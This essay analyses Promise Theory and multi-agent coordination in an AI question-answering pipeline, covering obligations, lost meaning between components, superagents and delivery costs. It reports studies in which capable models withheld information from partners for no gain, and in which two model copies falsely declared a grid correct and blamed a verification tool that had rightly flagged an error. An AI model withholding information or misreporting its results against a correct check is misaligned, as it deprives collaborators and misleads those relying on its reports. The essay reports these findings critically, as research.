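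### The case for obligations and commitments

Bergstra and Burgess define an obligation as an imposition that carries a cost or penalty for non-compliance. It generally involves three agents: an authority, the agent it obliges, and the agent that benefits. People who work with obligations usually mean something more useful than the command and threat this definition suggests.

In *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems* (1994), Morris Sloman separated obligation policies, which define what a human or automated manager must do, from authorisation policies, which define what it may do. Each policy specifies which managers it applies to and which objects they act on. Because the policies are separate from the programs that interpret them, an administrator can change the behaviour of many machines without rewriting their code. One obligation policy could require every reasoner in a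 company to attach citations, including reasoners installed later. With promises, each reasoner would have to accept the rule for itself. Sloman's approach relies on programs to interpret policies faithfully, which is reasonable where one organisation owns all the programs.

Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, addresses a question that every designer faces: what should a component do once it has already failed in its duty? Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that this is surprisingly difficult. Let $g$ mean that a draft stays within the passages and $w$ that it carries a warning, and read $O$ as "it is obligatory that". The designer wants drafts to stay within the passages, wants no warning on those that do, and wants a warning on any draft that strays. One draft strays:

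$$O g, \qquad O(g \rightarrow \neg w), \qquad \neg g \rightarrow O w, \qquad \neg g.$$

The first two statements imply $O\neg w$, and the last two imply $O w$, so the reasoner must both add a warning and not add one. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, even though the designer's rules are sensible. Later logicians resolved this conflict by making conditional obligation a basic notion, often written $O(w \mid \neg g)$, which looks similar to $b|c$.

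Promise Theory avoids the contradiction because it draws no conclusion about what the reasoner must do. The reasoner promises to stay within the passages and separately promises to give a warning if it strays. When it strays, an observer judges that it has not kept the first promise and looks for the warning. But the designer also gets no proof that the rules are consistent, and some component still has to detect that the draft has strayed.

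Commitment accounts are closer to Promise Theory. In *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999), Munindar Singh describes a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes something to a creditor, within a wider group. Agents can create, discharge, cancel, delegate or assign a commitment, and a creditor can release the debtor. Because commitments are public, others can know that one exists without examining the debtor's internal workings, so the account suits autonomous programs as well as Promise Theory does. It also gives the creditor a standing claim. If the retriever's owner commits to keeping the index up to date and then stops, the reasoner's owner can invoke the commitment.

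*A static theory of promises* denies that promises and commitments are the same, but it defines a commitment as a private decision in favour of an intention, which needs no communication. The later book describes a commitment as a promise to which one is committed, possibly one that the agent promises not to withdraw. Neither definition includes a creditor, so the denial doesn't apply to commitments as Singh defines them.

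For many philosophers, making a promise is enough to create such a claim. John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), holds that a promise essentially counts as undertaking an obligation. "I intend to come" and "I promise to come" may report the same plan, but only the second gives the listener grounds for complaint if the speaker stays at home. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains where the obligation comes from. Roughly, someone who deliberately leads another person to expect something, knowing that this person wants to be assured of it, must do it unless the other person releases them or there is some special justification. Scanlon's explanation starts from expectations, as Promise Theory does. In both, a promise helps because the other party can plan around it, but they differ on whether upsetting those plans wrongs anybody.

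### The arguments against obligation

Bergstra and Burgess use "obligationism" for the opposing view that promises have a unique capacity to create obligations, and that the obligation fully captures what the promise is about. They reject this view, though they don't deny that promises can create obligations. They admit that their comparison is lopsided because they have no proper definition of an obligation, which they say they "cannot fathom".

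*Promise Theory* lists four points in favour of obligations. Promises seem to create them; deontic logic has studied them for more than fifty years; laws give them a formal status; and they often lead people to make promises, as when a cat's owner has a legal duty to get it fed during a holiday and a friend promises to do it. Bergstra and Burgess answer that none of this gives obligations priority over promises. That is fair, but the third point deserves a fuller answer than theirs, which is that physical laws have the status of promises. Unlike a planet following physical laws, a supplier can break a contract.

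Several of their arguments on the other side depend on what one counts as a promise. They argue that a deceitful promise can't easily count as an obligation that the promiser has taken on. But Searle allows for insincere promises, and holds that the liar is bound like anyone else. They also argue that some promises concern the past, such as "I promise that the cat got fed", and so leave the promiser nothing to be obliged to do. Searle would call that an emphatic assertion.

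The claim that computers cannot feel ethical responsibility is also weaker than it looks. Sloman's obligation policies need a program to interpret them, but that program does not need a conscience. If a resistor can promise a resistance of 500 ohms without thinking, it is hard to see why a program could not have an obligation without feeling it.

The argument from locality is better. An agent makes its own promises, so it has the information to resolve conflicts among them, whereas obligations can come from many sources at once. Suppose a privacy officer requires the reasoner to leave out all personal names, while an editor requires it to quote passages in full. The two may never have met. When a passage contains a name, the reasoner can't obey both, and it can't resolve the conflict without going back to each of them. If both had to obtain a promise instead, the reasoner's owner would see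 the conflict in one place before agreeing to anything.

Bergstra and Burgess go too far when they conclude from this that obligations can be inconsistent but promises cannot. Their own book describes an agent that promises to attend meetings in Oslo and Amsterdam at the same time. Two agents can also make incompatible promises, one to keep a door open and the other to keep it shut. *A static theory of promises* handles this by restricting the claim to matters over which the promiser has overriding control. Promises still have the advantage that a single agent can notice the conflict, but an administrator who keeps all the obligation policies in one place has much the same advantage.

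### Where the disagreement matters

Within one company's software, the two approaches often describe the same arrangement. An obligation policy that a program has agreed to interpret is an imposition that the program has promised to accept. Bergstra and Burgess show how to simulate an obligation using promises. The reasoner promises to follow an authority on citations, the authority promises citations to the user, and the reasoner is then in effect obliged to provide them. In practice, somebody who writes obligations tends to assume compliance, while somebody who draws promises has to check whether the acceptance promise, $-b$, is missing. Bergstra and Burgess offer no comparison to show whether this check prevents more faults.

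The disagreement matters when an agent wants to stop. In the simulated version, the reasoner can withdraw its promise to follow the authority, and the obligation disappears with it. On Singh's account, a debtor can also cancel a commitment, but the wider group may penalise it or require something in exchange. On Scanlon's, the person who received the assurance must agree to let the matter drop. The simulated obligation therefore lacks the feature that defenders of obligation care about most, which is that it continues to bind an agent that has changed its mind.

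Burgess objects that many authors misunderstand contracts as trades in obligations that agents *must* fulfil, and that this is impossible for autonomous agents. The objection confuses two senses of "must". If "must" means that nothing can prevent an agent from acting, it never applies to autonomous agents, but obligations don't imply that. Chisholm's puzzle begins with an agent that has failed in its duty, and Singh's debtor can default. Saying that the retriever's owner must keep the index up to date means specifying what the owner owes if it doesn't.

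*A static theory of promises* accepts that a witness who promises in court to tell the truth creates an obligation, and that one may not be able to understand this promise fully without the concept of obligation. Bergstra and Burgess therefore claim only that a large class of promises can do without it. A resistor's coloured bands clearly belong in that class. A paid contract to keep an index up to date is much more like the witness's promise, because the customer has given something in return and a court may enforce it. An obligation adds little between the retriever and the reasoner, since neither program has anything to lose by breaking it, but it helps the companies that own the programs settle who pays when the index goes out of date.

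## How meaning is lost between components

Two components can keep both promises of an exchange and still interpret the same data differently. Suppose the retriever attaches a date to each passage. Its programmer meant the day the document entered the store, but the reasoner treats it as the publication date. If somebody scans a safety guideline from 1998 into the store in 2025, the system presents it to users as a guideline from 2025. Both components have kept their promises, since the retriever supplied a date and the reasoner used it. The checker finds the same date in the draft and in the passage, so it passes the answer.

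### Private languages and the shared part

Burgess distinguishes three languages in any exchange: the sender's, the receiver's, and a "co-language" in which the two cooperate. Each agent has its own internal language, and no authority can make these languages the same without the agents' consent. If $L_S$ is the sender's language, $L_R$ the receiver's and $L_{SR}$ the co-language, then what can pass between them is

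$$b_S(L_S) \cap b_R(L_R) \in L_{SR}.$$

This is the same overlap of offer and acceptance as before, except that each side now states its promise in its own language. Anything only one side has, such as a "provisional" mark the reasoner doesn't recognise, is still lost.

The date is a harder case because it falls inside the overlap. Burgess accepts that the part both agents comprehend "may still mean different things to each". The formula can't express this difference because an intersection only compares the items on two lists, and "date" is on both. In his paper on attention, Burgess describes the overlap as a bound on what the agents communicate. This is the safer reading, since the overlap limits how much meaning can pass but doesn't guarantee that any does.

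Error correction can restore a message that a noisy line has garbled, but it doesn't help here because the date arrived intact. Burgess points out that an agent doesn't choose to misinterpret a message, and that a small misalignment is enough to produce an error.

### Translating PUT, GET and APPEND

Burgess illustrates translation with two tiny languages for moving data. The first has the words PUT, GET and APPEND, and the second has SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK. PUT translates as SEND, and GET as RECEIVE. APPEND, which adds data to the end of something, has no single equivalent, so it becomes SEEK + FORWARD + SEND, which finds the place, moves forward and writes.

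He collects these translations in a matrix, $L$, in which each row translates one word of the first language:

| | SEND | RECEIVE | SEEK | FORWARD | BACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GET | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APPEND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To translate a message, count how often each of the three words occurs and multiply by $L$. One PUT and one APPEND give

$$(1, 0, 1)\,L = (2, 0, 1, 1, 0),$$

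or two SENDs, one SEEK and one FORWARD.

Burgess considers two languages fully consistent only if translating a message and then translating it back leaves it unchanged, whichever language it started in. The return translation would have to be a true inverse of $L$. No such inverse exists, because the matrix has three rows and five columns, so the return translation reduces five independent counts to three and loses information. For example, BACK has a column of zeros, so no message in the three-word language produces it. SEEK occurs only together with FORWARD and SEND, so it has no translation by itself.

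Burgess concludes that the translation works in one direction only. A round trip that starts in the three-word language does succeed, however. Given two SENDs, one SEEK and one FORWARD, the SEEK must have come from an APPEND, which also accounts for the FORWARD and one of the SENDs. The other SEND must have been a PUT. (This ignores word order, which the matrix doesn't record. A program that writes first and then moves forward has the same counts, but puts the data in the wrong place.)

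Now suppose an application uses the three-word language and a storage program uses the five-word one. When the application sends APPEND, the storage program reports the steps it took, and the application can match them to its request. But if the storage program moved BACK and overwrote the end of the file, it can't report this in the application's three words. The application therefore can't interpret a report of something it didn't request, which is usually the report it most needs.

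Even a perfect round trip doesn't prove that a message was understood. A faulty translator might turn PUT into RECEIVE and GET into SEND, then reverse both on the way back. Every PUT would return as PUT and every GET as GET, so the test would succeed even though the storage program reads whenever it should write. The round trip detects lost distinctions but not consistent mistakes. The misread date is a consistent mistake. If the reasoner sent the word "date" back to the retriever to check it, the retriever would confirm it.

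Burgess also recommends languages that can express both doing and undoing something, so that agents can check what they did. This is useful, but it is different from being able to translate in both directions. APPEND could translate perfectly into a language that has no word for removing what was added. To detect the swapped words, somebody would have to check the outcome, for instance by writing a file and seeing whether it exists.

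### Small and large vocabularies

A designer can reduce misreading by restricting the messages components may send each other. Burgess compares a fast-food outlet, where customers choose from a short menu, with a diner where they can specify their breakfast. The outlet is quicker and more predictable, but it can't handle a request that isn't on the menu.

Suppose the retriever may report only OK, EMPTY or ERROR. The reasoner will almost certainly recognise the words, but it may misinterpret what they cover. EMPTY might mean that no document matches the question, or that the search ran out of time before finding one. In the first case the reasoner should tell the user that the store contains no answer, and in the second it should try again. As Burgess says, a standard word is standard only to its creator, and repeating it doesn't make it clearer. The receiver must have agreed to a specific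 version of the vocabulary. If the retriever's owner later splits EMPTY into two codes, a reasoner built for the old version may recognise neither.

With a larger vocabulary, the retriever could remove the ambiguity by writing "No match yet, but the search stopped after two seconds." It could also contradict itself, as in "No document mentions the merger. The closest one sets out its terms." Burgess considers it risky to resolve ambiguity by adding words, because at some point saying more makes things worse. He says agents can find that point only through dialogue and mutual assessment.

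He also claims that larger languages are more likely to overlap. That is probably true of their words, but the words in a large language tend to have more meanings, so more of the shared words may be understood differently by each side. Specialised languages add to the problem by borrowing ordinary words. Mathematicians, for example, give "normal" and "almost all" technical meanings that a general reader won't suspect.

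Stored messages can also be misread because a later reader may lack context that the writer took for granted. For example, a note in the document store that calls a price list "current" is clear on the day somebody writes it. Two years later, everyone still knows the word, but the note is misleading.

One sensible compromise is for the retriever to send a short code that determines what the reasoner does, along with a sentence that explains the code. The reasoner then has to promise which takes priority if the two conflict.

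### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same language model can misunderstand each other, even though they share a vocabulary, training and presumably associations. Burgess calls it a temptation to expect otherwise. Each copy selects from the shared language according to its own context, and the contexts are independent. If the retriever were also a language model, it might have read the store's cataloguing rules and know that "date" means date of entry, while an identical model working as the reasoner had not.

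He offers no experiment, but *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a closely related one. It extends a 2025 maze test by Davidson and colleagues to 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models. A single copy of a model received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. Separately, two copies of the same model each received half the information and exchanged messages until one proposed an answer. The puzzles were easy for one copy with all the facts, so any drop in the pair's score came mostly from having to work together.

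Every model's average score dropped. The weakest models lost roughly half of what they achieved alone, and stronger models lost less. For all 11 models, the loss was largest on spatial puzzles, where the two copies could describe the same place in different ways. If one counted rows from the top and the other from the bottom, they would use "row 2" for different rows. This fits Burgess's explanation well, although the loss may also be larger on these puzzles because one wrong step ruins the rest of a path.

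Sun and colleagues also paired different models. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 0.35 out of 1. One copy paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, averaged about 0.73, and two copies of Sonnet averaged 0.87. A capable partner evidently helped the small model more than an identical one did. The stronger partner may have completed most of the task itself, so the result doesn't mean that different models understand each other better.

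In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, work together on four puzzles, and the pairs succeeded in 60.5% of 400 attempts. They did worst, at 34%, when one copy had to describe abstract shapes that the other couldn't see. But Hernandez and Wilson didn't test a single copy with all the information, and some pairs failed because a copy misread an image, so the 39.5% failure rate doesn't measure how often the copies misunderstood each other.

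Some failures between models happen because one model withholds information from another. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told models to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where helping carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. By automating one side of the communication, they found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. In Promise Theory's terms, these models failed to make or keep the offer of information, so the recipients had no message to misunderstand.

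The experiments support Burgess's claim that sharing a model doesn't ensure understanding, but they are weaker evidence for his reason. Sun and colleagues traced the losses to copies that made claims neither half of the puzzle supported, didn't ask for missing facts, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Only some of these failures involve divergent meanings. The loss also shrank as models improved, so the newest models may lose less than the ones tested.

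### Errors along a chain

In a chain, each component interprets what it receives and passes on its own version. Burgess says that an intermediate component replaces the intention it received with its own promise, and that it can distort a message deliberately or unwittingly. He contrasts this with the layers inside a neural network, where the mathematics assumes that each layer receives exactly what the previous one sent. That assumption is unjustified between separate components. A component can also miss a message if it checks for messages too slowly.

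Burgess states that misunderstandings multiply along a chain, but gives no numbers. Suppose each handover preserves the meaning 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The front end passes the question to the retriever, the retriever passes its findings to the reasoner, and the reasoner passes a draft to the checker. The meaning survives all three handovers with probability

$$0.95^3 \approx 86\%.$$

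For ten handovers, it is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%,$$

and after fourteen it is below half. To keep 95% over ten handovers, each one would have to preserve the meaning about 99.5% of the time.

Errors at different handovers are often not independent. If a badly worded question confuses every component, the errors fall on the same questions. At one extreme, the same 5% of questions go wrong at every handover, and the meaning survives 95% of the time however long the chain is. At the other, each handover fails on a different 5%, and ten handovers preserve the meaning only 50% of the time. Shared weaknesses therefore do less harm in a chain than between two retrievers that are meant to back each other up. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related can say only that the figure for ten handovers is between 50% and 95%.

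The calculation also assumes that lost meaning is never recovered. If the reasoner receives the user's original question along with the passages, it may detect that the retriever searched for the wrong thing. It cannot do this if each component receives only its neighbour's version. Finally, the calculation treats meaning as either preserved or lost, but meaning can be partly lost, as when a summary keeps the main claim and drops a qualification.

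None of these experiments measured a long chain. Sun and colleagues tested only pairs, and in most of their failed conversations at least two of the four faults occurred together, which is some reason to doubt that the faults are independent. Hernandez and Wilson found that pairs still working at turn 12 had a 37% chance of eventual success, and those still working at turn 20 had a 19% chance. They suggest that misalignment compounds over time, but hard puzzles also take longer, which may explain part of the decline.

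### Restating, confirming and repairing

People seldom rely on a message being understood the first time. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 theory of grounding, a speaker presents something and the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Together they build common ground, which *The Collaboration Gap in Human–AI Work* (2026) describes as the shared beliefs, assumptions, goals and awareness that make coordinated action possible. Grounding requires more than an acceptance promise, which gives no evidence of how the reasoner will read the passages.

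Suppose each receiver restates the message in its own words, and the sender spots 80% of the misreadings and explains again, with the same 95% chance of success. One handover then preserves the meaning with probability

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 98.8\%,$$

and ten handovers preserve it about 89% of the time instead of 60%. Most of this gain depends on the second explanation being different from the first. If the retriever answers a query about "date" by sending "date" again, the reasoner will make the same mistake. "Added to the store on 3 March 2025" would correct it.

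Instructions to communicate more carefully help language models. Sun and colleagues told their pairs of models to state only facts they could trace to a source, ask their partner specific questions, combine both sets of facts explicitly, and recompute the answer before accepting it. This recovered about 38% of the loss. Recovery fell to about 10% without the instruction to recompute, and to 18% without the instruction to ask questions. Dropping the instruction to combine the facts made almost no difference. The margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that a receiver should work through a message and not merely acknowledge it.

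Hernandez and Wilson gave GPT-4o a similar set of instructions, including to describe things by several distinguishing features and to confirm shared understanding before continuing. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. They tested all the instructions together, so it is unclear which ones helped. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, whereas models that withheld information needed a small incentive to share it.

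When two components confirm each other's understanding, the confirmation is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In one of Hernandez and Wilson's puzzles, the two copies had to reproduce a pattern on a grid. A verification tool correctly reported that one square was still wrong, but both copies declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

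## How the promises of parts become a promise of the whole

Even if the four components understand each other, none of them alone can supply the answer the user wants, one that the document store supports. Since no agent may promise anything for another, it isn't obvious who could promise the user that answer.

### Promises that only the whole can keep

A *superagent* is a group of agents that appears, from outside, to make promises as a single agent. The standard example is a radio. Each resistor promises a resistance and each capacitor a capacitance, but only the assembled circuit promises sound. *Promise Theory* also gives a chemical example, in which two atoms promise hydrogen, a third promises oxygen, and the three together promise water.

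The members of a superagent make interior promises to each other and exterior promises to agents outside it. The members that deal with the outside form its surface. In the question-answering system, the front end is on the surface because it deals with the user, and so is the retriever if another company owns the document store. The checker is in the interior, and the user won't know it exists unless the designer reveals it. As with a single agent, the person drawing the model chooses the boundary.

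Some exterior promises belong to a single member, such as the front end's promise to display text in a readable size. Others are *irreducible*. Let $b_s$ be a promise the superagent makes to some recipient, and let $b_a$ range over the promises that its members already make to the same recipient. The superagent's promise is irreducible if no set of members satisfies

$$b_s \subset \bigcup_a b_a .$$

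A radio's promise of sound meets this definition, because no component promises the listener anything of the kind.

The definition also classes some less interesting promises as irreducible. Suppose three copies of the reasoner each promise the user 10 drafts a minute. Together they can promise 30, but the union of three promises of 10 is still only a promise of 10, so the formula makes the promise of 30 irreducible even though it is just a sum. A lemma that Bergstra and Burgess attach to the definition seems closer to what they mean, since it excludes plain sums of promises of the same type. The formula also counts only promises made to the recipient. If the members promise the user nothing directly, everything the whole promises the user is irreducible, however ordinary.

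Bergstra and Burgess are also inconsistent about whether the whole still makes a promise to an observer who can see its parts. They claim that the promise of water is no longer a promise to someone who can see the separate atoms. A page later, they say that the components' promises don't replace the higher-level promise and are only prerequisites for it. The later view is more plausible, because an engineer who opens a radio and sees the resistors still expects the radio to play.

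They conclude that anyone who breaks a system down into parts must also record the higher-level promises, or the parts won't add up to the system again. In a bag of loose resistors and capacitors, every component keeps its promise, but the bag makes no sound. Similarly, if the checker received the passages for the previous question, it would correctly compare each draft with them, but its verdicts would be useless.

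### Who makes the promise

In *Promise Theory*, a single member of a group may declare an irreducible promise, which no member can keep alone. The book's example is a troop of soldiers that promises to surround a house. The commander can announce the promise, or the soldiers could agree among themselves and announce it together.

According to the book, the leader makes this promise "on behalf of the group". That is compatible with the theory's one basic rule if the commander's announcement is an assisted promise, like the reasoner's promise of an answer that depends on the retriever. The commander promises that the troop will surround the house if the soldiers take up their positions, and also promises that they have agreed to do so. If the commander never asked them, the announcement gives no assurance that they will act, just as the front end's banner gives no assurance of careful reasoning.

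Similarly, a manager who staffs a project by assigning tasks imposes them without knowing whether the workers are able or willing to do them. The manager can instead invite offers, choose a set that covers the project, and then promise the project to the company together with the chosen workers, on condition that they deliver what they offered. From this promise, the company learns that the skills exist and that somebody has worked out how to combine them.

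In the same way, the front end can honestly promise the user supported answers once it has the promises it needs from the other three components. The outcome still depends on those components keeping their promises. If the checker passes a bad draft, the user gets an unsupported answer even though the front end has kept every promise about its own behaviour. The user will probably blame the front end because it is the only component they know about, so its owner has good reason to collect the other promises first.

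Sometimes the recipient infers a promise of the whole that nobody declared, which Bergstra and Burgess call an emergent promise. People expect sound from a radio because of its shape, and when a page lists sources under each answer, they expect the sources to support it. The designer may then face an expectation that no component promised to meet.

A whole can also accept things that no part can accept alone. The 27 dishes of the Very Large Array, a radio telescope in New Mexico, together pick up detail that no single dish could. But outsiders may wrongly assume that an acceptance covers every member. If the front end accepts questions in Norwegian and the retriever can search only in English, the system has accepted questions it can't answer.

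Strictly speaking, then, the members make the promises. Bergstra and Burgess hold that a superagent acts only through its members, even though its irreducible promises can't be located in any one of them. A promise of the whole is a short description of many smaller promises and how they connect. Such descriptions are useful, but a designer who writes one still has to arrange the smaller promises and their connections.

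### Designs, leaders and traces

The parts of a radio fit together because they follow a design. Burgess describes them as agreeing to subordinate themselves to it. This is only figurative for a resistor, which is soldered into place. For a program it means accepting a specification, and for an employee it means following a procedure, which people may do badly because they get distracted or change their minds. Burgess expects collaboration to become less predictable as the members become more complex. A language model's predictability would presumably fall between a resistor's and an employee's.

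He treats leadership as a form of *calibration*, in which several agents align with one source that each has agreed to accept. A leader holds standard information in a single place, and can be a trail, a signal, a compass direction or a rule as well as a boss. Followers promise to follow the leader and so give up part of their autonomy.

A one-page glossary could do this job for the question-answering system. If it defines "date" as the date of publication, and all four components promise to use that version of the glossary, the reasoner will no longer treat the scanning date as the publication date. The retriever still has to find the right date. All four components would also use a very poor standard if the glossary defined "supported" as "shares three keywords with a passage".

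A shared leader reduces the number of links between agents. If each of $n$ agents deals only with the leader, there are $n$ links, whereas linking every pair of agents takes $n(n-1)/2$. For four agents the numbers are 4 and 6, but for twenty they are 20 and 190. However, the leader may become a bottleneck, and if it fails, all its followers lose their guide at once. Bergstra and Burgess consider centralisation the most effective way to maintain a single purpose. Without it, agents may settle into arrangements that work locally but divide the purpose between them. Hierarchies are a compromise between full centralisation and none. Bergstra and Burgess expect hierarchies to form for economic reasons, but resist the common assumption that organised behaviour always needs a hierarchy.

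They also argue that calibrating agents takes more communication than coordinating them. Coordination only requires sending each agent the message it needs, while calibration also requires replies. The designer can send all four components the new glossary in a second, but won't know whether they interpret it the same way until they respond.

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages, by leaving information in their surroundings. Biologists call this *stigmergy*. Ants leave trails for other ants, and Burgess points out that people do much the same when they build roads and write books. If the retriever finds that a document is out of date and attaches a note to it in the store, another copy of the retriever running a week later can read the note and skip the document.

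The store still has to promise to keep the note, and the later copy has to promise to accept it. Burgess acknowledges that this creates a security weakness, since anyone who can write to the store can mislead every component that reads it. He makes a similar point about social conventions, which save people from spelling out every detail but leave them open to exploitation by anyone who ignores the convention.

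### Teams and swarms

In a swarm, the agents are alike and leaderless, and patterns emerge from their simple behaviour. In a *team*, as Burgess uses the word, the agents have different roles, each with clear promises. These terms describe how agents are behaving at the time, not what kind of agents they are. Bees may be a swarm in flight but have distinct jobs inside the hive.

A swarm holds together because its members all get roughly the same benefits from it. For animals, these include protection from predators, less risk of getting lost, and a chance to mate. In the June paper, Burgess describes a flying swarm by two variables, the direction of flight and the distance between neighbours. Animals risk colliding if they fly too close together and losing the group if they fly too far apart. Each animal must be visible to its neighbours and sense where they are, but it doesn't need to know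 the shape of the whole swarm.

The main benefit of a team is the division of labour. *Promise Theory* gives the example of two people trained to deal with a fire. Both could run for the extinguisher, or both could phone the fire brigade. If they promise to take one task each, both tasks start sooner.

The four components of the example form a team, while eight copies of the reasoner working on the same question are more like a swarm. If one copy stops, the other seven continue and the system may slow slightly, but if the only checker stops, no other component has promised to do its job. A designer can combine the two by putting several interchangeable copies in each role, though each role then needs something to divide the work among its copies.

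### Delivery through one intermediary

The reasoner's answer reaches the user only through the front end. In the simplest arrangement, which Bergstra and Burgess call "fire and forget", the reasoner pushes the answer to the front end, which pushes it to the user. This usually works if the front end and the user have both promised to accept what they receive. If the user's browser loses the answer, somebody has to start the process again, and the reasoner receives no report of the failure.

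They contrast this with a set of promises about the final state. Let $E$ be the state in which the user has the answer, and $P$ the front end's delivery of it. The notation $E(P)$ is shorthand for an assisted promise of $E$ that relies on $P$. The full arrangement has four offers, on the left, and four matching acceptances:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{+E(P)} \text{user}, & \text{user} &\xrightarrow{-E(P)} \text{reasoner},\\
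\text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{+E} \text{front end}, & \text{front end} &\xrightarrow{-E} \text{reasoner},\\
\text{front end} &\xrightarrow{+P} \text{reasoner}, & \text{reasoner} &\xrightarrow{-P} \text{front end},\\
\text{front end} &\xrightarrow{+P(E)} \text{user}, & \text{user} &\xrightarrow{-P(E)} \text{front end}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the top line, the reasoner promises the user an answer through the front end, and the user agrees to receive it that way. Next, the reasoner promises to give the answer to the front end, and the front end promises to take it. In the third line, the front end offers a delivery service, and the reasoner agrees to use it. Finally, the front end promises the user to deliver whatever the reasoner gives it, and the user agrees to accept delivery, for example by keeping the page open.

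Using eight promises to deliver one answer has an advantage over "fire and forget" because an agent remains responsible for the answer if delivery fails. A front end that promises only to send the answer has finished once it sends it, even if the answer never arrives. If it promises that the user will have the answer, the promise is unfulfilled until the answer arrives, so the front end should try again. Bergstra and Burgess add a rule that no broken promise may cancel any of the others. They call the result assured delivery, which is a little too strong, because a front end that has crashed permanently will deliver nothing, whatever the other agents have promised.

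### Three intermediaries

The whole question-answering system is a longer chain of the same kind. The retriever starts it, the reasoner, checker and front end are the intermediaries, and the user is at the end. Unlike a courier with a parcel, each intermediary changes what it receives, but Burgess notes that the same pattern covers such changes without any alteration. It consists of ten offers, each with a matching acceptance:

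| From | To | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | User | An answer from the store, with the help of the other three |
| Retriever | Reasoner | Passages |
| Reasoner | Retriever | A draft, with the checker and front end to take it further |
| Reasoner | User | A draft, given the passages and the help of the checker and front end |
| Reasoner | Checker | A draft based on the retriever's passages |
| Checker | Reasoner | A check, with the front end to deliver the result |
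| Checker | User | A check, given the draft and the help of the front end |
| Checker | Front end | A checked draft |
| Front end | Checker | Delivery |
| Front end | User | Delivery of the checked draft |

Components pass work down the chain, from the retriever to the front end, and send assurances back up about what will happen next. Each intermediary also makes its own promise to the user.

The retriever learns about the checker only through the reasoner, so it could not tell if the reasoner misreported what the checker had promised. Burgess suggests that the intermediaries could also make promises directly to the agent at the start of the chain, so that the retriever would receive promises from both the checker and the front end.

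The pattern has another difficulty, which Burgess doesn't discuss. He wants the user to be able to ignore the helpers and deal with the system as a single service, but in the pattern the user accepts a separate promise from each helper. Few people who ask a question will want to accept a promise from a checker. In practice, the front end would probably accept these promises for the user, who would then have to trust the front end's account of them.

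### Whether the cost grows as the square

Bergstra and Burgess state as a law that the cost of assured delivery grows as the square of the number of intermediaries, $N$, whereas the cost of "fire and forget" grows in proportion to $N$. The April paper repeats this law. If the law is true, a designer who doubles the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the cost of assured delivery.

The book gives the total number of promises for $N$ intermediaries as $4N(N+1)$. This correctly gives 8 for one intermediary, but it gives 48 for three, where the pattern above has only 20. The correct total is $6N+2$, which grows linearly with $N$. The number of pairs of agents that deal with each other directly also grows linearly. It is $2N+1$, because each intermediary is linked to the agent before it and to the user, and the first agent is also linked to the user.

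There are two ways to arrive at a quadratic law. Burgess recommends that when trust is minimal, every agent should make promises to every other. Since there are $N+2$ agents in all, this requires

$$\frac{(N+2)(N+1)}{2}$$

pairs, which does grow as the square of $N$.

The other way is to count how often the promises mention a component. In a longer chain, each promise tends to mention more agents. With three intermediaries, the retriever's promise to the user mentions all four components, and with ten it would mention eleven. With $N$ intermediaries, the offers mention components $(N+1)(2N+1)$ times in total.

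| Intermediaries | Linked pairs in the pattern | Promises in the pattern | Mentions of components | Pairs if every agent deals with every other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| 10 | 21 | 62 | 231 | 66 |

The law therefore holds for the number of relationships in a group with minimal trust, but not for the number of promises in the pattern. It also holds for the work of writing and reading the promises, if that work depends on how many components they mention. For a chain of three or four intermediaries, none of these numbers is large. With ten, a designer would save a lot of work by not linking every component to every other.

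Burgess's suggestion of direct reports to the start of the chain is a compromise that adds only $N-1$ pairs, for a total of $3N$. With three intermediaries that makes 9 of the 10 possible pairs, but with ten it makes only 30 of 66. The number of pairs would still grow in proportion to the length of the chain. The retriever could then detect a misreported promise, but could not tell whether the checker's own report was truthful.

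### How quickly the whole can respond

In the June paper, Burgess gives limits on how long a chain takes. If step $i$ takes a time $\Delta t_i$, the total time $T$ satisfies

$$\max_i \Delta t_i \;\le\; T \;\le\; \sum_i \Delta t_i .$$

Suppose the retriever takes 2 seconds, the reasoner 6, the checker 3 and the front end 1. The system takes 12 seconds to answer if each component waits for the previous one to finish. It can take as little as 6 if the steps overlap, for instance if the checker starts on the first paragraph while the reasoner is still writing the second. Burgess adds that the measured time depends on the resolution of the observer's clock.

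The upper limit leaves out delays between steps. Burgess says one must add the time an agent takes to receive and assess the result. A checker that looks for new drafts only every 5 seconds can add up to 5 seconds of waiting. Sending a rejected draft back to the reasoner adds at least 9 more seconds. A designer who promises the user an answer within 12 seconds will sometimes break that promise, even if every component is as fast as its owner claims.

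Burgess also claims that a collective can deliver only at a slower rate than any of its members. This is true of the time a single answer takes to pass through the chain, which can't be less than its slowest step. But when several agents work in parallel, the claim is false for the number of answers per minute. *Promise Theory* shows this with a group of servers behind a dispatcher, which shares out requests among them. The group's capacity is the smaller of the servers' combined capacity and the dispatcher's capacity.

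A reasoner that takes 6 seconds per draft can write 10 drafts a minute, so three can write 30. If the dispatcher can handle 25 a minute, the group can promise 25, which is more than any single reasoner could. But the checker needs 3 seconds for each draft, so the system can't promise more than 20 answers a minute. A second checker would raise that limit to 25, while a fourth reasoner wouldn't change it.

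### Joint intentions and shared plans

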